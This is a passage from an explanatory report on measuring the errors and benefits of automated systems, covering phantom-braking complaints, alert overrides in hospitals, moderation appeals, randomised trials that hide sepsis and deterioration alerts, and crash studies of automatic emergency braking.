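Researchers can also search logs for places where vehicles brake repeatedly, since a metal bridge or a steep driveway may fool the sensors every time. Flannagan and colleagues found 55 such locations in their year of Cadillac data. Most of the repeat events were at low speed, generally in driveways and car parks, and each location involved only one car. They concluded that unwanted braking caused by particular places was not a significant problem. But their data came from about 1,000 cars spread over 46 states, so two of them would seldom have passed the same problem location. A manufacturer with a million cars on the road could run a much better test.

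### Complaints

Regulators often first hear about needless braking from drivers. Complaints cost almost nothing to collect and can reveal a problem that no tester thought of, but they are a poor measure of how common or dangerous the problem is.

In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating reports that Teslas were slowing suddenly on open roads, which drivers called phantom braking. The investigation covered about 695,000 cars and concerned cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, not automatic emergency braking. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road.

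NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to the regulator. Adding Tesla's own records and removing duplicates brought the total to 25,900, so the regulator's complaints made up fewer than 5% of the known reports. Even the larger figure leaves out drivers who pressed the accelerator and never reported the braking.

The number of complaints also depended on the news. It rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, and NHTSA found that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. There were only 19 in all of 2025. Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem, so the braking may have become rarer. Drivers may also have got used to it, or stopped seeing articles that told them where to complain.

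Some of the pattern in Tesla's data matched its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which suggests that the problem had a technical cause and wasn't just a product of publicity. But NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case, citing a low demonstrated hazard. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

Far fewer complaints can point to a more serious problem. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks whose AEB may have braked for objects that were not there. After removing duplicates, the regulator had 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. It began a more detailed stage of the investigation in October 2025.

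| Investigation | Vehicles | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Reports involving a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, closed June 2026 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 |
| Daimler, as of October 2025 | 250,000 (estimated) | 347 | 1.4 | 24 |

The Teslas have about 27 times as many reports per vehicle as the trucks, but all the crash reports are about the trucks. Professional drivers may be less likely to complain to a regulator about their employer's vehicle. People are also more likely to report false braking when it ends in a crash, so the 24 crashes don't mean that 7% of false brakings cause a crash. Daimler said the vast majority of false brakings were very brief and slowed the truck by 5 mph.

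Complaints are more informative when the vehicles and the people reporting are similar. Daimler offered four AEB systems on these trucks. Three were versions of its Detroit Assurance system and had similar failure rates, while trucks of the same models and years with the fourth, OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims. Publicity and drivers' habits probably affected all four about equally, so the gap is decent evidence that the systems really differ.

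### Alerts that clinicians override

When a clinician dismisses an alert, hospital software can record an override. Hospitals can use the override rate as a substitute for complaints, but a high rate doesn't prove that the alerts are bad, because the rate depends on the staff as well as the software.

In an invented example, two wards each get 1,000 alerts, of which 180 are correct. Staff in both wards override 800.

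| Invented example | North ward | South ward |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of needless alerts | 760 | 656 |
| Overrides of correct alerts | 40 | 144 |
| Needless alerts accepted | 60 | 164 |
| Correct alerts accepted | 140 | 36 |
| Override rate | 80% | 80% |
| Share of overrides that dismissed a correct alert | 5% | 18% |

Staff in the north ward read the alerts and mostly judge them well. Those in the south ward dismiss four out of five whether or not they are correct, as one would expect if they had stopped reading them. This is alert fatigue, and it can produce the same override rate as good judgement. If the hospital improved the software until most alerts were correct, the south ward's override rate might not change. Time of day can also matter. At Johns Hopkins, staff were more likely to dismiss correct sepsis alerts in the evening or at night.

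To tell the wards apart, the hospital would have to get clinicians who weren't involved to review the charts from a random sample of overrides. The reviewers should see only what staff could have known when the alert appeared, because a reasonable override can look careless to someone who knows the patient died. They should also judge the alert and the override separately. If a patient has sepsis and is already on antibiotics, the alert is correct and the doctor is right to dismiss it.

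Accepted alerts need checking too. In the north ward, 60 of the 200 alerts that staff accepted were unnecessary, and some of those patients may have had tests or drugs they did not need.

Alert fatigue is also hard to detect from the responses people make. In the truck study, drivers with Company A's system got about seven warnings an hour for following too closely, and those with Company B's got about 14 an hour for leaving their lane. All the safety managers agreed, to some degree, that false alerts affect drivers negatively. Yet drivers' average braking reaction times to AEB and to urgent collision warnings did not change over the months. That is mildly reassuring, but the average includes only the times drivers reacted, so it could have stayed the same even if they had begun to ignore more of the warnings.

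### Appeals against removals

People affected by an intervention on a social media platform can dispute it directly. The European Commission says that users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the EU's Digital Services Act took effect, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. These decisions include removals, hidden posts and account suspensions.

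As with disputes over posts left up, the 30% probably overstates the error rate for all decisions, because people mostly challenge the ones they think are wrong. Dividing the reversals by all removals probably understates it, because that counts every unappealed removal as correct. Many people never notice that a post has gone, don't know how to appeal, or don't think it's worth the trouble.

Suppose a platform removes 1 million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly:

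| Invented example | Removals | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful | 50,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Correct | 950,000 | 38,000 | 2,400 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 58,000 | 17,400 |

The platform reverses 30% of appealed removals and 1.7% of all removals. Neither figure is close to the real rate of wrongful removal, which is 5%. The platform also made mistakes in its reversals, restoring 2,400 posts that broke its rules.

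Both figures also depend on the appeals process. If the platform hid the appeal button, fewer people would appeal, and reversals would fall as a share of all removals even if the software removed just as many harmless posts. If the platform made appealing easier, many people with weak cases might appeal, which would lower the share of appeals that succeed.

Independent reviewers also see only the cases that people bring to them. The Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases.

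### Reviewing a random sample

The remedy is to have people review a random sample of all removals, whether or not anyone appealed. If the platform in the example reviewed 1,000 removals, it would expect to find about 50 wrongful ones, for an estimated rate of 5% with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 6.5%. This takes much less reviewing than looking for missed posts, because mistakes are far more common among removals than harmful posts are among everything the platform left up.

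The reviewers shouldn't know what the software decided. If every post they see was removed, they will soon realise it and may start to defer to the original decision. The platform can prevent this by mixing in posts that it left up. Two people should judge each post independently, which also lets the platform measure how often they agree, and a third can settle disagreements.

If reviewers mistakenly clear 2% of the posts that did break the rules, the estimate will rise from 5% to almost 7%. Until the review is over, the platform has to keep removed posts and enough of the surrounding conversation to make sense of them, because a joke between friends can look like a threat without the messages before it.

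A single average could hide a group that the software treats badly, just as the pooled truck figures hid Company B. As with missed posts, the platform may therefore need separate samples for smaller languages such as Slovak.

Even a perfect re-review would count the removal of a harmless post as correct if the post broke the platform's rules. The Commission says that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms and conditions, while the rest dealt with content reported as illegal.

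## Randomised trials in which the AI runs unseen

Reviewers can judge whether an alert looked necessary, but not what would have happened without it. A hospital can estimate that by hiding some of its alerts at random.

The software scores every patient as usual. When a score crosses the threshold, a computer in effect tosses a coin to decide whether the nurse sees the alert. If the alert is hidden, the software still logs it, so the AI runs silently for that patient. Researchers then follow both groups from the moment of the alert, shown or hidden, and count the same outcomes in each.

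Suppose the invented hospital does this for 20,000 stays, twice as many as before, and flags 2,000 patients:

| Invented trial | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths | 54 | 60 |

Nobody knows Y(0), the outcome without an alert, for any single patient whose alert the nurses saw. But chance alone decided which patients those were, so without alerts the two groups would have had about the same death rate. The 60 deaths in the hidden group therefore estimate how many of the other 1,000 would have died in silence:

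average of Y(1) − Y(0) among flagged patients ≈ 54/1,000 − 60/1,000 = −0.6 percentage points.

That is 6 fewer deaths, the same net gain as before, when the alert saved 10 patients and killed 4. (With numbers this small, the difference could easily be luck.)

Researchers have to measure time from the same point in both groups. *A Randomized Trial Evaluating Automated Notifications*, the plan for a study of heart-valve disease, counts the time to treatment from the date when a notification goes out or would have gone out. Researchers should not use later alerts to choose which patients to compare. If prompt treatment stops some patients in the shown group from setting off a second alert, those who still set one off will be sicker than the patients who do so in the hidden group.

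### Patients the system never flags

The trial can't show whether an alert would have helped in the 120 missed cases per 10,000 stays, because the software generates no alerts for them. The hospital could find out by lowering the threshold so that the software also flags the 1,000 patients just below the current one, and then showing a random half of the new alerts.

An alert system can also affect patients it never flags. Nurses may check them less often because there has been no alert, or because needless alerts take up their time. If the hospital randomises patients, the same nurses look after both groups, so any such harm affects both and doesn't show up in the comparison. If it randomises whole wards, it can compare all patients on wards with and without the system, flagged or not.

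### Four trials of sepsis and deterioration warnings

Randomised trials of these systems are still uncommon. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* reviewed 22 studies, only one of which was randomised.

Researchers at Stanford sent sepsis alerts by text page to nurses and doctors for some patients and hid the alerts for others. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, Leisman, Deng and colleagues tested pages that reminded clinicians to finish the recommended treatment before a three-hour deadline. SCREEN, a trial in five Saudi hospitals, tested pop-up sepsis alerts. In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) displayed risk scores for only some beds on a heart ward.

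| Trial | Unit of allocation | Patients or visits | Main outcome | Shown | Hidden | Deaths, shown and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford alerts | Patient | 1,123 | New antibiotic order within 3 hours | 35% | 37% | 6.2% and 6.8% |
| Reminder pages | Alternate weeks | 1,377 | All recommended treatment ordered on time | 29.6% | 21.1% | 8.4% and 8.3% |
| SCREEN | Ward | 60,055 | Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | As main outcome |
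| Displayed scores | Cluster of beds | 10,422 | Hours free of deterioration | No significant difference | | No improvement |

The Stanford alert was fairly accurate. A researcher who read the charts behind 98 alerts judged 63 of them correct. But about two-thirds of patients in both groups were already on broad-spectrum antibiotics when the alert fired, so it often gave doctors no new information.

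Two later trials at Columbia University avoid this problem by excluding patients already being treated for sepsis. The registry entry for one, *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, lists 25,668 patients in four groups: no alert, an alert to the nurse, an alert to the prescribing clinician, or alerts to both. It marks the trial as completed but gives no results. The other trial, in inpatients, has 12,284 patients and the same four groups.

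The reminder pages clearly changed what doctors did. But the 29.6% would have been misleading on its own, because doctors in the control group ordered everything on time for 21.1% of patients without a page. About seven in ten of the apparent successes would therefore have happened anyway. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* reports that clinicians complied after 38.2% of pages from a similar system, but without a control group, we can't tell how much of that compliance the pages caused.

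The nearly equal death rates in Leisman and colleagues' paging trial (8.4% and 8.3%) are weak evidence that the pages saved nobody. With about 700 patients in each group, chance could shift the difference by around 3 percentage points either way. Even if the pages had prevented a third of the deaths, or added that many, the trial would still have had a fair chance of producing these rates.

The display in Keim-Malpass and colleagues' trial had no clear effect, possibly because it came with staff training but no instructions to respond in any particular way. Clinicians also moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with a display, which mixed the trial's groups.

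### SCREEN and the stepped wedge

SCREEN included 45 wards, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The software ran on all of them from the start, with its alerts hidden. The researchers then switched on the alerts for one batch of wards at a time, in random order, until every ward had them. This is called a stepped-wedge design because the switched-on wards form a staircase on a chart of the schedule.

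According to Critical Care Reviews, 937 of 29,442 patients died in hospital with the alerts on, and 961 of 30,613 died with them off. These crude death rates are almost identical, but after adjusting for time period and ward, the researchers calculated a relative risk of 0.85 (95% range 0.77 to 0.93), which is a 15% lower risk of death with the alerts on.

Both results can be right. In a stepped wedge, most patients without alerts come early and most patients with alerts come late, and SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, through the arrival of COVID-19. Suppose the alerts prevent 15% of deaths, but patients are sicker in the second half of the trial:

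| Invented stepped wedge | Alerts off | Alerts on |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 720 deaths in 24,000 (3.0%) | 153 deaths in 6,000 (2.55%) |
| Second half | 240 deaths in 6,000 (4.0%) | 816 deaths in 24,000 (3.4%) |
| Total | 960 deaths in 30,000 (3.2%) | 969 deaths in 30,000 (3.2%) |

Within each half, the death rate is 15% lower with alerts. The totals don't show this because most of the patients with alerts arrived when death rates were higher.

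A physician argued in Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* that SCREEN should not change how hospitals work, since crude mortality did not differ and any benefit was minuscule. A reader replied there that the crude difference means little in this design, and that the adjusted result amounts to about one death prevented per 200 patients admitted. The reader's argument is stronger. Preventing one death per 200 admissions would be a large benefit for a warning that costs little per patient.

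But the adjustment has to be right, and the pandemic made that difficult. In SCREEN, 11.8% of patients with alerts on had a COVID-19 diagnosis at admission, compared with 5.2% with alerts off. If the pandemic hit some wards harder than others, an average adjustment for each period might not correct for it. The researchers also dropped data from wards that became intensive care units. The range of 0.77 to 0.93 doesn't cover all the uncertainty, since it assumes that the statistical model is correct.

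The trial counted anyone who left hospital alive within 90 days as a survivor, so it did not count deaths at home. When alerts were on, more patients started dialysis or a similar treatment (4.5% against 3.6%), and more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. Both differences remained after adjustment.

SCREEN, too, tested more than software. Its *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes staff training before each ward's alerts went live, along with feedback and audits. A hospital that installed only the alerts might not get the same result.

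### Trials with fewer deaths, and a trial of AI advice

Two other large trials found lower mortality. One tested an AI that reads electrocardiograms and warns doctors about patients at high risk of dying. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that researchers randomised 15,965 individual patients, and that 3.6% died within 90 days with the warnings, compared with 4.3% without. The reduction was mainly among patients the AI rated high risk, as expected if the warnings caused it.

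The other trial tested CONCERN, which calculates risk from how often nurses check a patient and what they write down. NEJM Journal Watch reports that across 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes the aim as making nurses' instincts visible to the whole care team. Perhaps CONCERN did better than the Stanford alert because it gave doctors information they did not yet have, though the two trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

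*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of written advice from a large language model, GPT-4o, at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

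Expert reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnoses and treatment plans that officers recorded with the AI. In 1,000 cases where the AI raised its most serious alert, the experts rated 92% of its advice safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 195 cases. Newer models may give better advice, but that would not help much if officers still didn't follow it.

### Patients, clinicians or wards

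Randomising patients is the most efficient design, but it has a weakness when staff learn from the alerts. A doctor who gets ten sepsis alerts may start to look for the same signs in patients whose alerts the software hides. Those patients then receive some of the benefit, which researchers call contamination, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians for this reason, but officers in the two groups worked side by side and could discuss cases, 306 patients saw officers from both groups, and a configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to the AI. Randomising whole wards or hospitals prevents more of this contamination between groups, but in SCREEN nurses still acknowledged alerts for 12% of the flagged patients in the control group. Critical Care Reviews attributes this to transfers between wards and the changeover periods.

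Larger units have a price. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information than a patient of a different doctor would. The required number of patients grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of patients per cluster and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike they are. The Kenyan officers saw about 90 patients each. With an ICC of 0.01, which sounds tiny, a trial like theirs would need 1.9 times as many patients as one that randomised individuals.

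Contamination also raises the number of patients a trial needs. If a share c of control patients get the full benefit of the alerts, the measured effect shrinks to 1 − c of its true size, and the trial needs 1 ÷ (1 − c)² times as many patients. With an ICC of 0.01 and 90 patients per doctor, randomising doctors requires fewer patients than randomising patients once contamination exceeds about 27%. Randomising doctors may be better even at much lower levels of contamination, because contamination makes the estimate too small, while clustering only makes it less precise.

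A social media platform would face worse contamination. If it randomly left up some of the posts that its classifier flagged for removal, the same people would be affected by both the removals and the posts left up, and nobody could separate the two effects. It could instead hide flagged posts from a random half of its users, but the other half could still pass on what they had read. Randomising whole communities or countries would reduce this problem but leave far fewer units to compare.

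### When the harm is rare

For a trial that randomises individuals, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²,

where p₀ is the risk of harm with the alert hidden and p₁ the risk with it shown. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

In the invented trial, p₀ is 6% and p₁ is 5.4%. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.0511) ÷ 0.000036, or about 23,400 flagged patients per group. Because the software flags one stay in ten, the hospital would need almost 470,000 stays. If it followed all patients instead of only the flagged ones, the risks would be 1% and 0.94%, and it would need nearly 840,000 stays. The number rises because deaths that no alert could have affected add noise.

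The numbers rise quickly as the harm becomes rarer or the benefit smaller:

| Risk without the alert | Per group, if alerts prevent 20% of harms | Per group, if alerts prevent 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4,100 | 17,000 |
| 1% | 35,000 | 148,000 |
| 0.1% | 353,000 | 1.5 million |

Agweyu and colleagues had only 31 deaths and hospital admissions to compare, 14 with the AI and 17 without. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

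Trials are even harder to run for cars. If cars have 0.5 major collisions per million miles and a system prevents a fifth of them, a trial would need about 630 collisions across both groups, or around 1.4 billion miles of driving.

Researchers often measure care instead, because it changes more and they need fewer patients. About 410 patients per group would have been enough to detect the rise from 21.1% to 29.6% in the paging trial. In another trial, which ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes, 598 patients were enough to show that emergency patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours with alerts and 3.0 hours with the alerts silenced. (The alerts also went to pharmacists, who, according to PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*, reviewed the chart and met the clinician, so the software may not deserve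 all the credit.)

Faster or fuller treatment helps only patients who need it. In the paging trial, doctors stopped antibiotics within 48 hours for about a third of patients in both groups, and more than two-thirds had no positive culture. Many of these patients may not have had a bacterial infection. A trial that measures care can show that an alert failed to change it, as at Stanford, but if care did change, the trial can't show how many lives that saved.

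### How the number of alerts changes the response

Most of these calculations assume that an alert about one patient has no effect on how staff treat the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, give three reasons to doubt this. People may take more notice of an algorithm when they see its output in most of their cases. They may respond less when it flags more cases than they can handle, or when they have seen it make mistakes.

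A trial that hides half the alerts can produce a wrong estimate of the effect of showing them all. Suppose a nurse can act on 10 alerts a shift and the software produces 20. During the trial, the nurse sees 10 and acts on every one. After the trial, the nurse sees 20 and can still act on only 10, so the benefit per alert is half what the trial found. A trial can also underestimate the benefit. If a doctor starts to follow the software only after seeing its output for more than 60% of patients, a trial that shows it for 50% will show no effect, even though a full launch would have one.

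Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with the way people change as they use an algorithm. They propose measuring four effects, which an invented example makes easier to follow. These are clinicians' errors six months into a trial:

| Clinicians | Errors per 1,000 patients |
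|---|---|
| Never had alerts | 50 |
| Get alerts for the first time | 40 |
| Have had alerts for six months | 48 |
| Had alerts for six months and have just lost them | 56 |

The immediate effect is 10 fewer errors (50 to 40). The habituation effect is 8 more errors (40 to 48), perhaps because clinicians have begun to ignore the alerts. The global effect is therefore only 2 fewer errors (50 to 48). If a trial compared only clinicians who always had alerts with those who never did, it would show just this global effect. Its readers might conclude that the software has little to offer, when the better response would be to send fewer alerts. The skilling effect is 6 more errors (50 to 56), which suggests that clinicians have come to depend on the alerts.

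Wang and Baiocchi suggest measuring all four with a "stepped double wedge", in which some clinicians always have the software, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. Spreading clinicians over so many groups makes the estimate of the global effect less precise. But randomising case by case can bias that estimate, because a clinician who has seen alerts for half of all patients no longer works like one who has never seen any.

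### Comparing the human, the AI and the two together

A trial with hidden output can also show whether people make better decisions with an AI than without it. Selective labels are again a problem, because nobody knows which of the treated patients needed treatment. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that randomisation overcomes this problem when the aim is to find out which set of decisions has fewer errors.

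Suppose doctors decide whether to treat 1,000 patients without the AI's advice and 1,000 similar patients with it:

| Invented example | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated, then deteriorated | 70 | 50 |
| Untreated, stayed well | 630 | 640 |
| Treated, need unknown | 300 | 310 |

Chance formed the groups, so about the same number of patients in each needed treatment. If doctors with the AI left 20 fewer of them untreated, they must have treated 20 more. By the same reasoning, 10 more patients correctly left alone means 10 fewer treated needlessly. Doctors with the AI therefore made 30 fewer errors per 1,000 patients, even though nobody knows how many of the 300 or 310 treated patients needed it. In general,

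change in errors = change in missed cases − change in cases correctly left alone.

It is harder to judge how the AI would perform alone, because a doctor is involved in every decision in the trial. When the AI would have left a patient untreated but the doctor treated them, the outcome without treatment is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst cases for those patients, which gives a range for the AI's error rate relative to the doctor's. Sometimes the range is narrow enough to show whether the AI or the doctor is better.

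In a trial in Wisconsin, a judge saw an algorithm's risk score for some arrested people and not for others. The judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75% when the judge had, but seeing it did not significantly reduce the judge's error rate. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on more people.

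The method assumes that the AI affects the outcome only through the recorded decision. That is reasonable if an arrested person never learns about the score, but less so if a nurse who sees an alert checks the patient more often without ordering anything. The method also assumes no spillover between cases. Raji and Liu question this second assumption for the Wisconsin trial, where one judge saw the score only for even-numbered cases. The researchers who first analysed the trial tested for spillover and found none, though Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

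A "correct" decision here is also only a correct judgement of need, so the hospital still has to count deaths.

### The objection to hiding a warning

When a trial hides alerts, the software may identify a patient who is about to die while the hospital keeps the warning from the people who could help. Relatives who found out afterwards would have good reason to be angry.

The main reply is that nobody knows beforehand whether the warning helps. The Stanford alert made no detectable difference, SCREEN found signs of harm alongside fewer deaths, and in a trial of kidney-injury alerts, patients at some hospitals died more often with the alerts on. Patients whose alerts are hidden also still get the care that everyone got before the software arrived. If a hospital can train staff on only a few wards at a time, most patients will have to wait for the alerts anyway, and choosing the order of the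 wards by lot is at least as fair as any other way.

A stepped-wedge trial weakens the objection because every ward eventually gets the alerts. The objection still applies to a patient who dies on a ward that was due to get them the following month. The design also commits the hospital to launching the system everywhere before anyone knows the trial's result.

The objection is stronger when the warning is more reliable. In the invented hospital, 82% of alerts are needless, so hiding one rarely conceals anything important. A platform that knows its classifier is right 97.6% of the time would find it much harder to justify leaving up posts that the classifier flags as scams. Silence is also harder to defend if someone reads the hidden alerts as they arrive. At Stanford, study staff could see them only afterwards.

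Researchers handle consent differently. Stanford's reviewers classed the trial as quality improvement and waived consent. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, a London trial of alerts suggesting that patients with heart failure drink less, built consent into the electronic health record. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues obtained written consent from officers and patients, and 322 of the 10,913 eligible patients declined. But the trial had to exclude people who needed emergency treatment or lacked the mental capacity to consent. A sepsis trial with the same rule would leave out many of the patients an alert is meant to save.

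Stopping a trial early also has an ethical downside. Stanford planned to enrol 3,000 patients, but the hospital's quality committee ended the randomisation after 1,123 so that every eligible patient could get the alert. The trial found no sign that the alert worked, but it had too few patients to rule out that it did.

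## Comparisons when the AI cannot be switched off at random

A carmaker that sells automatic emergency braking (AEB) as standard equipment can't easily disable it in half its cars, and a platform may refuse to leave up threats of violence for an experiment. Evaluators then have to find a comparison in existing data. Every such comparison relies on an assumption instead of random assignment, and if the assumption is wrong, more data won't correct the result.

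### Cars that hit and cars that get hit

To compare crashes in cars with and without AEB, an evaluator needs to know how much each group drives, and in what traffic. Police reports don't include this. A method called quasi-induced exposure uses a second type of crash to estimate it. AEB should stop a car from running into the vehicle ahead, but it should make little difference to whether someone else runs into the back of that car. Cars that cover more miles or spend more time in heavy traffic get hit from behind more often, so these "struck" crashes give a rough measure of exposure. The evaluator calculates

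odds ratio = (striking ÷ struck crashes with AEB) ÷ (striking ÷ struck crashes without AEB),

and the estimated reduction in striking crashes is 1 minus this ratio.

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) has applied this method to far more cars than anyone else. Its members are carmakers and NHTSA, and a non-profit company, MITRE, pools their data and does the analysis. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) is especially useful because it also has mileage for each car, which allows a check on the method. It covers small SUVs and pickups from nine carmakers, in 16 states:

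| | With AEB | Without AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Striking crashes | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Struck crashes | 25,925 | 10,502 |
| Striking crashes per struck crash | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Miles driven | 66.8 billion | 23.7 billion |
| Striking crashes per 100 million miles | 9.1 | 22.0 |
| Struck crashes per 100 million miles | 38.8 | 44.3 |

The crude odds ratio is 0.47, a reduction of 53%. After adjustment for model year, state, calendar year and whether the car belonged to a fleet, the reduction is 48% (95% range 44% to 51%). PARTS got 50% (47% to 53%) with the same adjustments when it measured exposure by miles instead of struck crashes.

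This agreement is reassuring because the two measures have different weaknesses. Mileage takes no account of traffic. Crashes in which the car was struck do reflect traffic, but AEB could affect them too. Both estimates also classify cars by whether AEB was fitted at the factory, so drivers can't bias them by switching the system on only when the driving is easy, as they may with Tesla's figures.

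But neither measure shows how well people drive. Someone who keeps a long following distance will hit the car ahead less often, with or without AEB, and may still get hit from behind as often as other drivers. If such people were more likely to buy cars with AEB, both methods would count the effect of their caution as an effect of the system. An evaluator could reduce this problem by looking at models on which AEB went from unavailable to standard, since their buyers could not choose it separately.

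### Braking that gets a car hit from behind

Quasi-induced exposure has another possible flaw. If AEB brakes a car needlessly and the car behind hits it, the number of struck crashes goes up. These added crashes are a harm caused by AEB, but they also make AEB look better.

Suppose that AEB prevents no striking crashes but causes 20% more struck crashes. Cars without it have 100 striking and 200 struck crashes, and cars with it have 100 striking and 240 struck crashes. The odds ratio is 0.83, so the evaluator would report that AEB had reduced striking crashes by 17%.

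An increase of that size is plausible. In *Efficacy of automatic emergency braking among risky drivers using counterfactual simulations*, Seacrist, Sahani and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis of police reports in which cars with AEB and forward collision warning were 20% more likely to be hit from behind.

PARTS used its mileage data to test for this. After adjustment, cars with AEB had 6% fewer struck crashes per mile than cars without it (95% range 1% to 10%). That calculation added up the crashes and miles of similar cars. When PARTS analysed each car separately, the range widened to between 3% more struck crashes and 14% fewer, partly because the mileage estimates for individual cars were often inaccurate. Under both analyses, a 20% increase looks very unlikely for these car models.

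If AEB really reduces struck crashes by 6%, quasi-induced exposure slightly underestimates its benefit. A true reduction of 50% in striking crashes would give an odds ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.94, or 0.53, which the evaluator would report as a 47% reduction, close to the 48% that PARTS found.

However, the test measures only the net effect. Owners of cars with AEB may drive in ways or places that make them less likely to be hit, which could hide some collisions caused by needless braking.

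### Half as many rear-end crashes

The largest of these studies, PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports. It found that automatic emergency braking led to 49% fewer crashes in which the equipped vehicle struck another (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%).

The crude counts give 58%, so adjustment makes a large difference. It is needed because newer cars are more likely to have AEB and also tend to crash less for other reasons. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023, which suggests the technology improved. But so few of the newest cars lacked AEB that PARTS had to estimate how safe they would have been without it, by assuming that the trend from 2015 to 2019 continued. As AEB becomes universal, this method will run out of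 cars without it to use for comparison.

For pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, the reduction was 9% (3% to 14%). That is low compared with AAA's night-time tests, in which newer cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs. How often a driver is hit from behind is probably also a worse measure of how often the driver meets pedestrians than of how often the driver meets other cars. PARTS has a similar concern about crashes in which a car leaves the road, because these are more common in rural areas than rear-end crashes are.

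AEB can also make a crash less severe without preventing it. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found 55% fewer striking crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 42% fewer with serious or fatal ones. The 42% reduction includes crashes that AEB turned from serious to minor as well as those it prevented. The results for fatal crashes alone were too unstable to use, and PARTS notes that the assumptions of quasi-induced exposure may not hold for such crashes.

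An average of 49% may also hide conditions in which AEB does much less. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), published in August, compares the share of striking and struck cars that had AEB in different conditions. The last column below applies the odds ratio to those shares, without any adjustment:

| Condition | Striking cars with AEB | Struck cars with AEB | Crude reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
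| Dry road | 20.6% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Snow or slush | 27.7% | 33.8% | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 30.5% | 36.0% | 22% |
| Straight road | 20.5% | 37.9% | 58% |
| Curve | 25.4% | 37.3% | 43% |
| Driver aged 14–24 | 17.8% | 34.3% | 59% |
| Driver aged 75 or over | 31.5% | 44.5% | 43% |

PARTS warns that its comparison shows associations and does not measure effectiveness. Regional differences in how many cars have AEB could explain some of the winter result, for example. But it makes physical sense that AEB would prevent fewer crashes on ice, where a car may slide even if the system brakes promptly. The age pattern also matches the earlier study, in which the adjusted reduction was 52% for drivers under 25 and 35% for those aged 75 or over.

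Testers can use these results to decide where to look for missed cases. Testing only on straight, dry tracks would probably miss the worst of them.

### Just above and just below the threshold

Many AI systems score each case and act when the score crosses a threshold. If a platform deletes comments that score 0.9 or more, it removes a comment at 0.901 and leaves up one at 0.899, although the two are almost equally likely to break the rules. A regression discontinuity design compares outcomes for cases just above the threshold with outcomes for cases just below it, because which side these cases fall on is nearly random.

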